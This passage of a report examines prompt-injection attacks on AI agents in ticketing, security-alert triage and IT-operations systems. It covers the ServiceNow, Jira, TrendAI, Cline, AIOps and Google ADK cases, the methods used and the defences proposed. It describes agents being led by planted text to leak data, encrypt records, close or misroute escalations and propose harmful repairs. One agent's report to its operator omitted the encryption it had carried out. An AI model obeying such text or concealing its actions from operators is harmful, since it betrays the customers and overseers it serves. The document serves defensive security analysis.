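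ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests, but it is hard to tell how well it worked. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025), a documentation page from that July, explains that the feature detects and logs suspected attacks, and that customers can also set it to block the model's response. AppOmni does not specify which setting it used. If the feature was only logging, it could have detected the attack and still let it through. The defaults have since become stricter, and by March 2026 the feature blocked suspected attacks by default, with a medium severity threshold, according to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026). Detection was on by default for most built-in skills, but customers had to configure it for any skills they had built.

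### ServiceNow's response

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company also emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents and credited Costello with the finding. The feature was still on by default in early 2026. Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on themselves.

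ServiceNow has a reasonable case for offering the feature, since specialised agents that can call on each other are a large part of what it sells. Its case for having the feature on by default is weaker, because a customer who has never heard of agent discovery can't weigh its risks, and AppOmni found that most administrators didn't know the components behind it existed. AdExchanger contrasts this response with ServiceNow's quick repair of another flaw that Costello's team reported, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder by knowing only their email address. That flaw had an obvious fix, but according to Costello, the only real fix for the planted ticket is human approval, which would undercut the automation that customers are paying for.

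Since the December 2025 release, Chen explains, ServiceNow has required customers to set up role masking, which restricts an agent to some of the invoking user's roles. An administrator's agent could then categorise tickets without being able to make anyone else an administrator. Role masking would be less useful against the copied description, because an agent allowed to read and edit tickets has the permissions it needs to copy text from one to another.

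A later ServiceNow product, AI Passport, might do more. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026) describes it as a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and that other software can check while the agent is running. Each time one agent delegates to another, the permitted scope narrows. If the categorising agent could have passed on only its own authority to read tickets, the record management agent would have had no authority to edit one on its behalf. ServiceNow announced AI Passport in October 2026 but did not present it as an answer to Costello's research, and the announcement includes no test against planted text.

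### The Jira Service Management demonstration

The same problem had appeared on another vendor's help desk five months before Costello's research. In May 2025, Atlassian released a server that connects language models to its products, including Jira Service Management, where customers file support tickets. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to tools and data. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), of the network security company Cato Networks, showed how an outsider could exploit this connection.

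In the demonstration, the outsider filed a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer then used Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, to process the ticket through Atlassian's MCP server. The model retrieved internal data that the engineer could see but the outsider could not, and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The outsider never connected to the server. Waizel and colleagues describe the engineer as a proxy, although the engineer had only asked for help with a ticket.

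This case was simpler than the one at ServiceNow because a single model could both find the data and write it down. A company therefore can't prevent the problem just by isolating its agents from one another.

Waizel and colleagues also imagine an attack that changes many records at once. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request containing planted text. When a product manager uses an AI tool to answer the request, the text makes the tool comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake internal page. An employee who follows the link downloads malware. They did not demonstrate this attack, but the tool would need only ordinary commenting permission to post the links.

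Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, classed the demonstration as a familiar kind of data theft, the "lethal trifecta". The term refers to a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. In Jira, the way out was the ticket itself, which the model edited and the outsider logged in to read. This route is easy to overlook because nothing leaves the company's systems in an unusual way.

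In August 2025, the security company Zenity Labs published research showing the same weakness, in which planted instructions reached the coding agent Cursor through its connection to Jira (Snyk Labs, 2025).

Atlassian tells customers that connecting AI programs to its products through MCP is their own choice and that models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions. It advises them to give the AI only the access it needs and to require human approval before any action that changes data. Like ServiceNow, it leaves customers to do much of the work of guarding against such instructions. This is partly justified, because Atlassian doesn't control which model a customer connects or what else that model can reach.

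### A triage agent that encrypted customers' email addresses

An attacker can damage data without being able to extract it. Section 2 described an experiment in which TrendAI used a bug in a database connector to leak secret tokens. In another experiment in the same 2026 series, the attack needed no bug because the agent already had permission to change the database.

The agent read new support tickets and set their priority. It ran on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and used a PostgreSQL database that also held the company's customer records. A scheduled task started the agent at regular intervals, and nobody supervised it. TrendAI's researchers filed a ticket through the public support form and put instructions in the description field.

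When the agent next ran, it enabled the database's own encryption functions and replaced every customer's email address with encrypted text. It then set the ticket's priority, as it was supposed to. The operator saw only a final message that gave no hint of the encryption. In a real company, customers would have been unable to log in with their email addresses or reset their passwords, and receipts and other automatic emails would have bounced.

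According to TrendAI, the agent's system prompt had told it not to explain database operations, so that final message need not be read as a cover-up by the model. A company might well write such an instruction to keep its reports short, but here it kept the agent's most important action out of the operator's summary.

The agent also had far more access than its job required. TrendAI defends the set-up by rightly pointing out that any agent expected to update records would have permission to write. But setting a priority means changing one field of one ticket, which doesn't require permission to rewrite the customer table or install encryption functions. The payroll company's triage agent has no tool for editing customer records, so the same ticket could not have made it encrypt anything, though the ticket could still have led it to misuse the tools it does have.

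TrendAI compares the result to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The attack has a weakness as ransomware, because the key was in the ticket. The attacker would have to edit or delete the ticket and hope that the company had no other copy, such as a notification email. TrendAI suggests that investigators might also find the key in PostgreSQL's write-ahead log. That seems doubtful, because the log records changes to the data, not the text of commands. Restoring the table from a backup looks more realistic, but customers would be locked out in the meantime.

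The researchers also reproduced the attack in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in a custom agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. It worked with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1. Its success with models from three developers suggests that the problem was not limited to one product. However, the models were released between May 2024 and August 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. TrendAI gives no success rate for this attack.

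### Return-to-tool

TrendAI calls this kind of attack return-to-tool. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park defines it as a subclass of indirect prompt injection in which the planted instruction makes an agent use its authorised tools against whoever it serves. The term describes what the attacker does with the model's tools once indirect prompt injection has delivered the text to the model. An injection that only made a model write a misleading summary would not count, because it would involve no tool.

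The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older technique for attacking software that prevents an intruder's own code from running. The attacker instead strings together fragments of code already in the program. In Park's comparison, the agent's tools are the fragments and the planted text is the chain that connects them. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the attack on an agent sound harder than it is. Return-oriented programming normally starts from a flaw in the program and requires exact knowledge of where each fragment sits in memory, whereas someone who plants text in a ticket may not even need to know what the agent's tools are called.

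TrendAI demonstrated this with a simulated identity check like those banks carry out. A customer uploads a picture of a passport, and software converts it to text. An agent extracts the name, date of birth and other fields, saves them to a database, and shows them to the customer for confirmation. Hidden text in one picture made the agent copy other customers' passport details into a field of the attacker's record, so the details appeared on the attacker's confirmation page. The hidden text didn't specify any tools, so the agent worked out which ones to use.

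The researchers tried 200 such texts on 13 models. Most of the major developers had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. This shows that the weakness is widespread, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed, because a single leak was enough for a developer to be counted.

Park presents return-to-tool as a new class of attack. Planting text for a model is fairly new, but a customer also directed Tymshare's compiler to use its own permissions against Tymshare. Return-to-tool largely overlaps with the misuse of valid permissions defined in section 2, although that definition also includes cases like the finance director's email, where nobody redirects the model.

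### How the demonstrations compare

In the ServiceNow and Jira cases, the AI acted with a staff member's permissions, while TrendAI's triage agent used its own account. This difference affects who can notice an attack.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Whose permissions the agent used | What changed | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | A user who could file tickets but not read other people's | The administrator who invoked the agent | The user's ticket now contained another ticket's restricted description | The administrator, by reopening the ticket |
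| Jira Service Management | An outside customer | The support engineer who used the AI tool | The customer's ticket now contained internal data | The engineer, by rereading the ticket |
| TrendAI's triage agent | Anyone who used the public support form | The agent's own database account | Every customer's email address became unreadable | Customers who could not log in, and staff who saw emails bounce |

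In the ServiceNow and Jira cases, a person had asked for the run and might look at the result. But the change was in the attacker's own ticket, which staff have little reason to reopen after dealing with it. Nobody was watching TrendAI's agent, and the company would probably have learned of the attack from its customers.

All three cases are demonstrations by researchers at companies that sell defences. AppOmni's article promotes AgentGuard, a product that monitors agents. Waizel and colleagues recommend rules that customers can set in Cato's software. TrendAI also sells security products. The researchers chose the permissions, the models and the planted text, and none of them reports how often the attack failed. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that Costello found. The three results are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but a weak basis for estimating how many companies are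 exposed.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

No confirmed attack of this kind on a company's help desk is publicly known. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists the ServiceNow finding as risk research, not an incident. The closest real case involves Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automation in which Claude triaged new GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file. Claude could also run commands on the machine that hosted the job. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that an attacker could put instructions in an issue's title and get Claude to run code. That code could tamper with stored files that a separate job reused when it published Cline's nightly releases. The publishing job had access to the tokens needed to release new versions.

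On 17 February 2026, someone used one of those tokens to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. Cline published a clean version and cancelled the token about eight hours later. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, gives the number of downloads as about 4,000.

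The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January, but the company did nothing about it until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the automation within half an hour. While replacing its tokens, however, the company deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active.

The theft probably began with a planted issue. In *Clinejection*, Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, found suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by a tool Khan had published to demonstrate this kind of tampering. Khan considers the triage automation the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done but does not identify the issue used in the attack. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, says the attacker "reportedly"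 exploited prompt injection, while the grith.ai post treats this as established.

Even if a planted issue did start the theft, only part of the attack misused valid permissions. Claude would have been using its own permission to run commands, but the attacker published the false release with a stolen token. Like TrendAI's agent, Cline's triage agent had more permissions than it needed, since sorting bug reports doesn't require running arbitrary commands. Rizwan writes that giving the agent this power was functionally the same as giving it to every GitHub user. Cline has removed its AI triage automations and says that any future ones will be read-only.

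Planted instructions are easier to find on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on separate searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google drew on an archive of two to three billion pages a month and found that malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and the presence of instructions on a page doesn't show that any agent obeyed them.

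The evidence from one payment scam is similarly incomplete. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a website with hidden instructions telling AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's tests, 4 of 26 models made the payment. The scammer's account had received some money, but no payment matched the fee, so there is no sign that any agent outside the tests had paid it.

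TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports a more recent case, in which the security company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. The file had a name that coding agents look for, and they treat the contents of such files as instructions. It was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions to install malware and hand over session tokens, which keep a user logged in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. The company could not establish how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website placed it through the browser without the customer clicking on anything.

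## Closed tickets, lowered priorities and missed escalations

TrendAI's encrypted email addresses would have been noticed within hours, because customers could no longer log in. Other changes do harm by preventing a problem from reaching the person or process that should deal with it, so nothing is done about it. This is called escalation suppression. If the payroll company's triage agent closes ticket 4790, the report of unpaid salaries, no data leaks and every record stays readable, but the engineer who should have fixed the problem never hears of it. The agent needs no unusual permission to do this, because it routinely closes tickets and sets priorities.

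### What depends on a ticket's status and priority

Other software acts on a ticket's priority and status. At the payroll company, priority determines the deadline for a first response, whether the system pages the on-call engineer, and the order in which staff see their work. Changing the status to closed stops the deadline timer and removes the ticket from the list of open work. Managers get monthly reports that use the same two fields to count missed deadlines.

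In this invented example, ticket 4790 arrives at 9:00 on a Monday, payday for the customer's staff. The bank accepts same-day payments until 14:00, and the fault takes two hours to repair. Priority 1 tickets need a response within 15 minutes and priority 4 tickets within three days, and the system sends a reminder halfway through each period. Text in another ticket leads the agent to change ticket 4790 from priority 1 to priority 4 before anyone is paged.

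| | Priority 1 | Priority 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Page to the on-call engineer | Monday 9:00 | None |
| Reminder | Monday 9:07 | Tuesday 21:00 |
| Response due | Monday 9:15 | Thursday 9:00 |
| Repair finished, if the response comes at the deadline | Monday 11:15 | Thursday 11:00 |
| Salaries paid | Monday | Thursday |

The permitted response time has grown from 15 minutes to 72 hours. An engineer who answers on Wednesday afternoon will be ahead of the company's deadline, and the ticket will count as a success in the monthly report.

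The customer could shorten the delay by phoning, and tickets from other customers might also shorten it. If the same fault had stopped salaries at 40 companies, an attacker would have to suppress all 40 tickets, because any one left at priority 1 would page the engineer. Suppression therefore works best when only one party can see the problem, which is often the case when the attacker caused it. For example, an attacker who has secretly changed one customer's bank details has a good reason to delay that customer's complaint for three days.

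### Four ways to suppress an escalation

Closing a ticket as a duplicate or as resolved is the most thorough way to keep it from being handled. The customer is the person most likely to catch this, provided the system emails them about every closure and lets them reopen the ticket by replying. For a supposed duplicate, code can also check that the other ticket is still open and is from the same customer, but that check won't show whether both describe the same fault.

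A ticket with a lowered priority stays open, so somebody will read it eventually. But a lowered priority is harder for the customer to notice than a closed ticket, because a help desk may never tell customers what priority they have. A supervisor who reviewed downgraded tickets each day could catch the change within hours, and the company could also forbid the agent to lower priorities at all.

An agent can also send a ticket to the wrong queue. Misrouting an urgent ticket tends to fail quickly, because the system pages an engineer from another team, who sees the mistake. A less urgent ticket can sit for weeks in a queue that nobody has watched since the last reorganisation. An alarm for unclaimed tickets would catch it. The payroll company's agent can only misroute tickets by editing a routing rule, but an agent with a tool for moving single tickets could misroute one customer's tickets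 without affecting other customers.

Finally, the agent can write a falsely reassuring summary. The ticket's status, priority and queue stay correct and the engineer is paged, but the summary describes a minor delay for one customer, with a workaround, so the engineer doesn't investigate. The engineer could catch the problem by reading the original text, which is still in the ticket, and the system can make this easier by showing that text beside the summary. But companies that use a model to summarise tickets probably do so because staff don't have time to read them.

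### Why security alerts are a hard case

If a security alert disappears, no customer will complain. In a security operations centre, a central system collects logs from a company's computers and networks and raises an alert when something matches a rule. An analyst, or increasingly a model, then closes the alert or escalates it for a closer look. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review.

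The suspected attacker writes part of the evidence. When someone probes a website, the server logs the address they requested, the username they tried and their browser's description of itself. They can put almost any text in all three, so a single request can carry both an attack and text meant to excuse it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, note that writing to the logs this way requires no account and no access to the logging system.

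Cloud logs have the same weakness. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) reports that providers record file names and browser descriptions exactly as the client supplied them. It recommends separating such fields from those the provider fills in, and giving the model the client's text only in short, clearly marked pieces. The paper's prototype, which uses a language model to investigate intrusions, does not yet do most of this. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a new log format that stores free text apart from typed facts, but a company would have to change the software that produces its logs to use it.

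Help desks also receive untrusted text, but most customers want attention, so a ticket that asks to be ignored looks odd. An attacker who sets off a security alert wants it to be ignored, and has plausible excuses because administrators do many of the same things for legitimate reasons. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, call the input from security alerts "hostile by construction".

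### Experiments with misleading text in logs

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, built a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted instructions. They tested three production models against attacks with four goals: hiding activity, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and a combination of defences reduced this to 8.4%. Only hiding activity strictly counts as suppressing escalation, so the average is weak evidence of how often an attacker could hide an intrusion. The tests measured how the models analysed benchmark logs, and no company lost an alert because of them.

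Pandey and Bhujang's experiment matches the four forms more closely. They generated synthetic logs of attacks such as password guessing, added misleading text, and asked GPT-4o mini to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested each combination of task, defence and type of text on 120 malicious logs.

- **Labelling.** Blunt orders to disregard the task never worked. False claims of authority got 68% of the malicious logs labelled benign, or 15% when the prompt marked log fields as untrusted data. A model with power to close alerts would presumably have closed these.
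- **Severity.** The model rarely chose a milder label short of "benign", doing so in fewer than 8% of cases.
- **Summaries.** Text that imitated the structure of the model's own input succeeded in 96% of cases, meaning that the summary left out the attack, played it down or accepted the planted conclusion.
- **Recommendations.** In up to 39% of cases, the model advised taking no action or advised against escalating.

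The summary result is the most worrying for a company that has a person make every decision, since that person may rely on the summary. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit "benign" verdicts among the misleading summaries in that group, although the one they print does say the entry was classified as benign. The model had no tools in any of the tests, so the figures measure wrong answers rather than actions that took effect. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024.

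Models respond very differently to planted text. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) put commands into cloud logs and asked eight models to debug. The models ran the planted command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). This kind of attack leads to harmful repairs rather than missed alerts, but the spread is a good reason not to apply one model's figures to another.

Newer models may be better at resisting planted instructions than false innocent explanations. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and had two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, triage its alerts. Fixed instructions planted in the logs made flash-lite close one attack and Gemini 4 none. An attacker that invented innocent explanations, saw the verdict and tried again did much better. Of the attacks that flash-lite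 did not close on its own, this attacker got it to close 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% after one attempt and no higher after four.

A real attacker would seldom see the verdict, so the figures for a first attempt are more realistic than those for eight attempts. But an excuse doesn't look like an injection, because a triage model is supposed to consider evidence such as a log entry claiming that an engineer approved some unusual activity. Telling the model to treat the field as data doesn't help it judge whether that claim is true.

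Malware analysis shows a similar pattern. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that false background claims inside malicious files changed 30 of 35 verdicts from malicious to benign on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claims also lowered the severity ratings that GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave, which matters because security teams often order their queues by severity.

### Real alerts dismissed without any planted text

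Triage models also close real alerts when nobody has tried to mislead them. In one of Canale's simulated two-day runs, the earlier stages of detection found 39 attacks. Flash-lite then closed every alert for 17 of them (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%). These closures took effect in the simulation, so the attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. Both models also cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, which is what companies want them to do.

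Tsegai and colleagues tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts from recorded activity in a four-day attack scenario. The attack produced 225 of the alerts. Each agent could search the logs before deciding. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

Agents dismissed attack alerts partly because of how they treated empty searches. When searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. In four of the five designs, agents also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody may check the decision to close.

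Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the share that came from the attack. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from the design of the triage process, which can be improved. However, the test did not include planted text, which could also mislead the agent that challenges decisions because it reads the same logs.

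These percentages measure different things. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a website, which set off the same few rules many times. An agent could miss half of these alerts and still escalate the attack. Canale counted an attack as lost only if no alert for it remained. That is closer to what a company cares about, but Canale says the simulation used contains far more attacks than a real network.

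### From a wrong verdict to a missed incident

The experiments show that misleading text can produce wrong verdicts, and that triage models miss real attacks in simulation. They don't show that an attacker could use this to keep a real company from noticing an intrusion, which is an inference. For that to happen, the text would have to pass through the logging system intact and reach the model, the company would have to close the alert automatically on the model's verdict or otherwise rely on it, and no other alert or person could reveal the attack.

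*Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour from Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 security conference, tests earlier steps in that chain. It examines which attacker-written fields pass intact through a production logging system and influence the agents behind it. The effects it lists include suppressed detections.

No public report documents a case in which someone deliberately used planted text to make a model close, downgrade or misroute a real company's ticket or alert. The closest evidence is of intent. In *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), SentinelLABS describes malware that it links with high confidence to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages that seem designed to make a triage model abandon its analysis because its session appears to be failing. SentinelLABS also cites similar attempts documented by the security companies Check Point and Socket, but does not report that any of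 them caused a company to miss an infection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found planted instructions on the open web aimed at customer-support agents, among other systems, but the goals it lists are things like disruption and improving a site's reputation.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that suppression is rare. A successful attempt would leave a closed or low-priority ticket like thousands of others, and a company would have little reason to investigate it unless the underlying problem surfaced some other way.

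### How people and fixed rules compare

People dismiss real alerts too. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage with several cooperating agents, cites the breach at the US retailer Target, where warnings were lost among false alarms. A model that filters out most false alarms might let analysts give more attention to the remaining alerts.

The most direct comparison between a model and human analysts favours the model. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent that investigates security incidents recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The paper gives ranges of 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts, but these come from operational data, not from the same cases. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 48 of 50 real attacks in one data set and 4 of 5 in another. These results are hard to reconcile with the miss rate of 40% or more in Tsegai and colleagues'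 tests, unless the difficulty of the alerts and the design of the agent matter more than whether a model or a person does the work.

Fixed rules have a different weakness in that they often miss types of attack their designers did not plan for. In Canale's simulation, rules with carefully tuned exceptions caught 85% of attacks of the types they were designed for and 22% of attacks of other types. *CORTEX* mentions older automation that closes harmless alerts with few reported misses, but because it learns from analysts' past decisions, it could well have the same trouble with new attacks.

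Average error rates also don't show how far an attacker can choose which errors occur. An analyst who misses one alert in ten may not miss the one that matters to the attacker, and a colleague on the next shift may be more sceptical of the same false explanation. A model can make the same mistake repeatedly. When Canale ran one triage stage twice, the model gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, although Gemini 4 was less consistent in other tests. An attacker can also learn a fixed rule's limits, but an explanation for failed logins doesn't affect a rule that counts them. None of these studies gave analysts, rules and models the same alerts with the same misleading text, so it is unclear which an attacker could fool most easily.

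## Changes to settings, permissions and the automation itself

An edit to a routing rule can harm many customers, whereas closing ticket 4790 harms only one. Suppose the payroll company has a rule that sends complaints about unexpected changes to bank details to its fraud team. Six such tickets arrive on a typical working day, and few are urgent enough to page anyone. Text in ticket 4815 leads the triage agent to change the rule so that it sends these complaints to an unmonitored queue left over from the last reorganisation. Two working weeks later, that queue holds about 60 complaints from customers whose own tickets contained nothing misleading.

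The agent made only one unauthorised call. The ticketing system has applied the new rule by itself ever since, so complaints would still go to the wrong queue even if the company deleted ticket 4815, replaced the model or switched the agent off. Anyone who examines one of the 60 tickets will find that the system followed its rule correctly. The edit looks ordinary too, since updating these rules is part of the agent's job.

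A change to permissions can also outlast the agent. Costello's tests led ServiceNow's agents to give a user the administrator role, and that user could then log in and use the role without an agent. Attackers can also alter the automation's own settings. *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, lists examples such as changing the system prompt, replacing sources of knowledge and disabling security controls. These changes persist beyond a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration.

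### A harmful repair based on a false diagnosis

Some agents change configurations as part of their normal work. When a website starts returning errors, an operations agent reads the telemetry (logs, performance measurements and traces of requests passing between services), decides on a cause, and either proposes a repair or carries one out. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider could choose that repair. "AIOps" is short for AI for IT operations.

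The outsider in their study had no privileged access and did not know which agent or model the target used. As with security alerts, the attack relied on logs that record whatever a visitor typed. The attacker caused errors deliberately, because applications usually log failed requests, such as an attempt to follow a user who doesn't exist. The researchers' tool, AIOpsDoom, mapped an application's public entry points and then sent faulty requests with planted text in the fields a visitor can control. On a simulated social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the text. Enough errors also started the agent, because the test systems raised an alert after more than 100 errors in a minute.

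The planted text gave a false cause for the errors and a matching repair. In the paper's worked example, the false cause was an outdated web server, and the repair was an upgrade from a software source the attacker controlled. The agent looked at performance data first and reached the logs at the fifth of its six steps. It then adopted both the diagnosis and the repair. It also added the server's exact version to its report, a true detail the attacker had not supplied. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add such details and worry that they make a false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

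The attack succeeded in 90% of 180 trials, with five trials for each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs.

| What varied | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade to a vulnerable version 93%, malicious software source 88%, weaker security settings 88% |

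An attack counted as successful if another model, acting as judge, decided that the agent's proposed repair matched the one the attacker wanted. The researchers checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The figure counts proposed repairs, whether or not they took effect. In a company where an engineer approves each repair, some would presumably be rejected.

The hotel application was the hardest target because outsiders could insert text into its traces only as part of a web address, and URL encoding garbled the text. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at detecting that the log entries looked broken. Pasquini and colleagues first released the study in August 2025, and both models are now old, so 90% is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

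### Evidence without an instruction

The researchers also tried ten ordinary injection texts, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. All ten failed, and the agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of the runs. But a log entry that offered a diagnosis looked useful, because the agent's job was to find one. Two of the three detection products that the researchers tested missed every false diagnosis, and the third caught 15%.

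*PIPES* (2026) uses the term "state corruption" for attacks in which one part of a tool's response conveys information outside its intended role. A username field that contains a theory about the web server fits this description. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes a broader shift from manipulating prompts to manipulating evidence.

The AI Oops texts combined false evidence with something close to an instruction, because they recommended a repair. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) separates the two more carefully. It counts planted text as an attack if the text is meant to influence a decision that its writer has no authority over, whether or not it reads like a command. For example, a buyer's evidence in a dispute cites a false refund policy, and the agent pays too much while still doing its job of settling the dispute. Across 90 cases, attacks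 on targets such as the agent's objective, its decision rules and its beliefs about the current state succeeded 17.0% of the time. A defence that applied a policy to the agent's tools reduced this only to 15.4%, because the agent generally used the expected tools but with the wrong values.

In Shah's experiment with cloud logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but in 31 of 160 trials it attempted another dangerous command that it had come up with itself. It attempted none in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the misleading logs seem to have affected its judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with misleading ones. Shah's software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

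*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives a formal reason why better judgement cannot fully solve this problem. Imagine two situations in which an agent might take some action. In one the action is right, and in the other an attacker has faked the grounds for it. The agent has some evidence that it has verified and some that it has not, and both kinds look identical in the two situations. Whatever policy the agent follows, it must then take the action with the same probability, *p*, in both:

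- When the evidence is fake, the agent carries out the attack with probability *p*.
- When the evidence is genuine, it wrongly holds back with probability 1 − *p*.

The two error rates always add up to 1, so a more suspicious agent blocks more attacks only by refusing more legitimate actions. An agent can avoid this trade-off by verifying more, so that the two situations no longer look the same. The operations agent in the worked example could probably have done this, since it could run commands and test whether the web server lacked the feature. Verification would be harder for the payroll company's triage agent, which would need something like a staff directory to check a claim in a ticket that the fraud team has moved to a new queue.

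### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, removes outsiders' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it, so there is no need to judge that text. During set-up, the company runs the attack tool against its own application with a harmless marker in place of the false diagnosis. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to find where outsiders' text can appear. For each kind of entry, a language model helps to write a template that separates the application's own text from outsiders' text.

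When the agent later requests telemetry, the software replaces the visitor's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can see that one username appears in 40 failed logins. Engineers can still read the original entries.

The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded.

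They also tested whether the defence made the agent worse at its job. With no attack under way, a Flash agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 12 tasks three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. This is encouraging but rather narrow, because the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrongly configured port, and neither has much to do with visitors' text. The agent also failed five tasks every time without the defence, so the defence could not have made those results worse. A fault that occurs only when a surname contains an apostrophe would be a harder test, because the agent would see a label instead of the surname.

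The defence depends on finding every place where outsiders' text can appear. Pasquini and colleagues think the company has the advantage, since it can read its own source code and an attacker usually can't. They acknowledge that some telemetry may have too little structure for a template, and they recommend checking the templates by hand. A new release of the application could also add log messages that no template covers. The researchers tested the defence only against their original attacks, not against new ones designed to get around it.

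AIOpsShield also doesn't alter other inputs, including the tickets that trigger some operations agents. The payroll company couldn't use the same method on its help desk, because the triage agent needs to read what customers write. Telemetry is easier to protect because operations agents can usually work without the visitor's exact words.

### Google's triage agent and the comment it could post

In Google's case, one agent's output could start another agent with more power. Google's public GitHub repository for the Agent Development Kit (ADK), its software for building AI agents, used agents to handle contributions. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A triage agent then read the proposal and could label or comment on it.

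Only trusted people, such as collaborators, could start other automations in the repository. One of these ran when such a person posted a comment beginning with a particular mention, and it used the rest of the comment as the model's prompt.

In *I'll Just Call You*, a report from the security company Pillar Security, Lisichkin (2026) noticed that the triage agent posted its comments through adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status. An outsider could not start the privileged automation directly, but could submit a pull request whose text led the triage agent to post the comment that would start it. The automation would run because it checked that a collaborator's account had posted the comment, but not whose text had shaped it.

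Lisichkin tested this in Pillar's own copy of the set-up. Another researcher had already got the triage agent in Google's real repository to post a phrase the researcher chose, which is good evidence that outsiders could steer it there too.

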